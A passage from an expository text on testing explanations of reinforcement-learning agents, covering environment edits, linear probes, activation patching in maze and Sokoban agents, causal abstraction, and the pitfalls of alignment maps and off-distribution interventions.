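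The survey also found that the scores varied less between similar states than random scores did, by 96% in CartPole and 68% in a lunar landing task. Random scores are a very weak comparison, because a program that always answered "pole angle" without examining any agent would show no variation and would also agree with the physics. The survey's third check measured how well the model predicts the next state. The near-perfect result (a correlation of 0.9997 in CartPole) again concerns only the environment.

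Another experiment in the same survey shows how a false explanation could pass the physics check. The researchers gave a CartPole agent its four usual variables and eight extra ones that revealed the best action during training. When they then replaced the extra variables with noise, the agent's average return fell from 416 to 15. A second agent that received only the four usual variables scored 500 both times.

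The first agent had come to depend on the extra variables. These variables don't affect the cart or the pole, so an explanation based on an accurate model of the physics would give them little or no importance and rank the pole's angle first for both agents. That explanation would look sensible and stable but miss what the first agent relied on. Replacing the agent's inputs with noise revealed this dependence.

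### What a good test needs

A good test starts with a prediction that rival explanations don't share. A lower score in lazy-enemy Pong shows that the edit disturbed the agent, but that result fits several explanations. A more specific test would hold the opponent's paddle near the top of the screen while the ball heads for the bottom. An agent that follows the opponent should move up, one that follows the ball should move down, and one that is confused by the scene should do neither consistently. Writing the prediction down before the test matters because almost any movement can seem to fit an explanation afterwards.

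The change should also be realistic, which is difficult when two variables almost always go together, because any test that separates them has to create an unusual state. In Pong, the opponent lags slightly behind the ball, so small gaps between their heights occur in ordinary play. A researcher can start with gaps of that size and widen them gradually. If the agent already follows the opponent when the gap is small, its behaviour at larger gaps is less likely to be a reaction to an unfamiliar image.

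A control shows whether the change had its effect for the supposed reason. One kind of control is to make a change of similar size to something that shouldn't matter, as with the bricks in Breakout. Another is to test an agent whose driving variables we already know. For example, before trusting a scoring method on an ordinary CartPole agent, we could apply it to the agent with the eight extra variables and see whether it finds them.

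Testing several agents is also important, because two training runs can produce different policies. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured how robust ten agents per algorithm were to changes in Breakout after every million training steps. Repeated measurements across agents can show whether a weakness is typical of an algorithm and when it appears. A researcher who had tested only IMPALA agents in lazy-enemy Pong could easily have concluded that Pong agents don't depend much on the opponent's paddle.

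## Do interventions inside the network give better evidence?

In experiments on the game or the input, researchers change something outside the policy and observe the action. Because the policy is a program, they can also edit its activations, the numbers it computes between observation and action. If a Pong agent places its paddle using an internal estimate of the ball's height, overwriting that estimate should move the paddle even though the screen stays the same.

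*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a structural causal model, with H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are layers of activations and Y is the output. Setting one activation in H₂ to zero is then an ordinary intervention, and so is patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. The analyst knows these equations exactly, but doesn't know which activations correspond to anything a person could name.

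### Reading a variable from activations

Researchers often look for such activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a variable from them. A linear probe computes a score lₖ = wₖ · g for each possible value k, where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of learned weights. It then predicts the value with the highest score. If its predictions are accurate on new data, the activations contain easily extracted information about the variable.

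A probe measures dependence, as mutual information does, so it can detect information that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network for the two-signal controller copies both the sensor and the lamp into its hidden layer, then gives the lamp's copy a weight of zero. A probe can read the lamp perfectly, even though the lamp doesn't affect the action. If the network had discarded the lamp, a probe could still predict it almost as well from the sensor's copy.

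*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found such a gap in two general-purpose robot policies. Linear probes identified the object named in the instruction with essentially perfect accuracy, but the robots didn't reliably go for that object. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), another robot study, found that robots tended to succeed more often on instructions whose target a probe could read more accurately. The paper notes that this association doesn't establish causation.

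*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) points out that "the network represents this variable" can mean anything from "a correlated signal can be extracted" to "editing the signal steers the model". Only the claim about editing concerns what drives the action.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of the stronger claim. It studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

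About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to the layout of the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and picked out 11 that were most active wherever the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from other mazes and checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed that action in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when it had the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, but also something else.

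The researchers also set a single activation, out of 32,768, to +5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure how well this controlled the agent, they took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to each square. The average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are probabilities per step, so they somewhat overstate the control. At 0.647 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step route without a detour only about 1.3% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also represents the cheese's location in ways the researchers hadn't found.

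In a further experiment, subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding this difference had no effect. An analyst who had tried only addition might have concluded that these activations were irrelevant.

### Plans in a box-pushing agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an agent that learned this game without an explicit model of it was planning ahead. The agent's network has three recurrent layers, which run three times per move. Each layer stores 32 activations for every square of the 8 × 8 board.

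The researchers probed for two concepts at each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). Both describe future behaviour, so the researchers took the correct values from completed episodes.

A flexible enough probe could compute a sensible route from the board on its own, which would reveal nothing about the agent. To guard against this, Bush and colleagues limited their main probes to the 32 activations at the square in question and trained comparison probes on the raw board. The comparison probes did far worse. When they made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the plans they decoded became more accurate as the network kept computing.

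To change a plan, they added a probe's weights to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + wₖ

For example, adding the weights for "never" should make the network treat a square as one the agent won't enter. The researchers built levels with a short and a long solution, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. In one set of 200 levels the two routes were for the agent, and in another set of 200 they were for a box. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

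| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random vector | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well. On the agent's route, their success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five draws, so at least one draw per layer must have sent the agent the long way in most levels. Perhaps almost any large disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. The probe weights still did much better, so the edits are good evidence that the plan influences the agent's moves. The edits don't show which features of the board shaped the plan, which a researcher would still have to test by moving a wall or a box.

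*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that a similar Sokoban agent stores its plan in a form that researchers can read without probes. A high activation at a square in one of the network's "path channels" means that a box or the agent will move from there in that channel's direction. Erasing the information that the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, a fairer comparison because the groups are the same size, cut it by 41.3%.

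They then edited activations to make the agent take a different action. Editing the channels for box movement worked in 86.3% of cases, and editing along the probe directions worked in 82.5%. For agent movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes capture a "predictive, not causal representation", because they also give weight to channels that are only correlated with the plan. The gap is much smaller for box movement than for agent movement, so the box-movement probes seem to give weight mostly to the causal channels.

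The same researchers worked out how the network's weights extend a path from one square to the next. If they were right, strengthening those weights should let the network hold longer paths. They multiplied the weights by 1.4, and the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 level. This improvement is stronger evidence than a drop in performance would be, since damaging a network can make it worse for many reasons. They also found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

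*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied the probes from Bush and colleagues to Sokoban agents that don't repeat their computation within a move. In a network with fewer layers, the readable plan lagged at first and caught up over the next few moves. This result shows when a plan becomes readable, which may not be when the plan starts to guide the agent.

### When does a high-level variable explain a network?

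Causal abstraction provides a formal standard for claims like these. A high-level variable explains a network if matching interventions on the variable and on the network give matching results. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate the test with two-digit addition:

1. Write down an algorithm the network might be using. Here, it adds the ones digits, sets a "carry" variable to 1 if the sum exceeds 9, and adds the carry to the tens digits.
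2. Choose two inputs. The base is 27 + 64 = 91, where the carry is 1, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, where the carry is 0.
3. In the algorithm, replace the base's carry with the source's. The answer changes from 91 to 81.
4. In the network, replace the activations that supposedly hold the base's carry with those from the source, and check whether the network also answers 81.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which the two answers agree. Kekić and colleagues' method for condensing episodes into a single cause relies on a similar match between interventions at two levels.

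A network rarely represents a variable in dedicated neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap one coordinate between the two runs and convert the result back. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to make the network's answers agree with the algorithm's as often as possible.

To test whether a Pong agent's activations encode the ball's height, researchers need frames in which the ball and the opponent's paddle are far enough apart, just as they do when editing the screen.

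### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or, the rule that opens the valve when exactly one signal is on. The network was small enough to search extensively.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its output on their own, and then listed the logic gates that each circuit's neurons could be computing. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, about 45,500 in total. In a second search, they started from two algorithms for computing exclusive or (XOR) and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy,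 including some for each algorithm.

Many of these explanations are incompatible. For example, a network can compute exclusive or as "either signal, but not both" or as "only the first, or only the second", which have different intermediate steps. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

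These are toy networks, and a larger one that performs many tasks might allow fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They also discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation needn't be unique if it helps people predict or control the network.

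The ambiguity is less serious than these numbers make it seem when the question is what drives an action. All the explanations give the same valve output for each of the four combinations of signals, so they also give the same direct effect for each signal. They differ in what happens between input and output, which someone would need to know to edit the intermediate steps but not to tell whether the valve responds to the lamp.

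### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the alignment map, causal abstraction can match any algorithm to any network under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be counted, as texts and digital images can
- the activations in every layer still distinguish every input from every other
- some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output
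- the neurons can be grouped to match the order of the algorithm's steps
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, a flexible enough map can recover both inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and produce activations that make the network give that output. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network contributes little.

This also happened in practice, even where the last assumption failed. The researchers tested language models with random weights, which can't do any task, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm outputs the recipient's name. With non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%.

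One reply is that the theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new cases. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Another reply is that researchers can allow only linear maps, whose results followed the language model's real ability more closely as it trained. But this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always.

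Linear maps can also be misleading. Suppose the valve controller has a lamp unit that is 3 when the lamp is on and −3 when it is off, and a sensor unit that is 1 when the sensor is on and −1 when it is off. The valve opens when the sensor unit is positive, and the lamp unit isn't connected to anything. In the base run both signals are off, so the units are (−3, −1). In the source run only the lamp is on, so they are (3, −1). Copying the lamp unit's value from the source run into the base run leaves the valve shut. If we instead copy the coordinate along the diagonal between the two units, both units rise by 3 to give (0, 2), and the valve opens. This makes the lamp seem to control the valve, although the lamp unit has no effect on it.

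In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature, which combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that linear maps can find such combinations whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough, and show that this happens in trained language models. With one map, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the next verb was plural, although English has no such rule.

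It seemed that the carry could be read from two dimensions inside a model that does two-digit addition, using another map. The model probably doesn't rely on those dimensions to add, because its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8% when the researchers removed them, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such cases. Makelov and colleagues earlier described a version in which the first direction has no effect on the output, and called it an illusion. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction doesn't necessarily make an edit wrong. *Parasite Features* objects that the two directions are causally unrelated in normal operation, but defines "causally unrelated" only informally.

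The Sokoban edits are less exposed to this problem. They worked, but they could have failed, because Bush and colleagues trained their probes to predict the plan, not to change the agent's moves. When an alignment map is trained on the results of interventions, the training can find any route that produces the desired answer.

### What internal edits add

Experiments outside the network can change an agent's plan or memory only by changing what it observes. Internal edits can change the plan or memory directly while the observation stays the same. They might also separate variables that almost always vary together in the world. If a Pong network stores the ball's height and the opponent's height separately, a researcher could overwrite one without showing the network an unusual screen.

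But the edited activations may be unusual. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example with two activations whose natural values fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first activation from the rightmost point with the second from the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, 41% further out than any natural value. The paper also reports shifts away from natural activity in three common intervention methods.

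Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but if it activates a pathway that is normally silent, the action may change as predicted for the wrong reason. Off-distribution inputs pose the same problem. Grant and colleagues reduced the shifts by adding a penalty when training the alignment map, but they present this as a first step.

Internal edits also require choosing what to replace, what to replace it with and what to measure. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) notes that these choices can change the conclusion even when the network and data stay the same, much as saliency rankings changed with the colour of the cover. Negative results also need care. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a network needs a variable. The maze network tracked the cheese in at least 11 channels, so erasing one might have changed little.

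Experiments outside the network can reveal what an internal edit has missed. For example, moving the real cheese steered the maze agent better than editing all 11 channels. These experiments also leave the trained network unchanged. If moving the ball on the screen shifts a Pong agent's paddle but editing the supposed ball activations doesn't, the researcher has probably found the wrong activations, or only some of the right ones.
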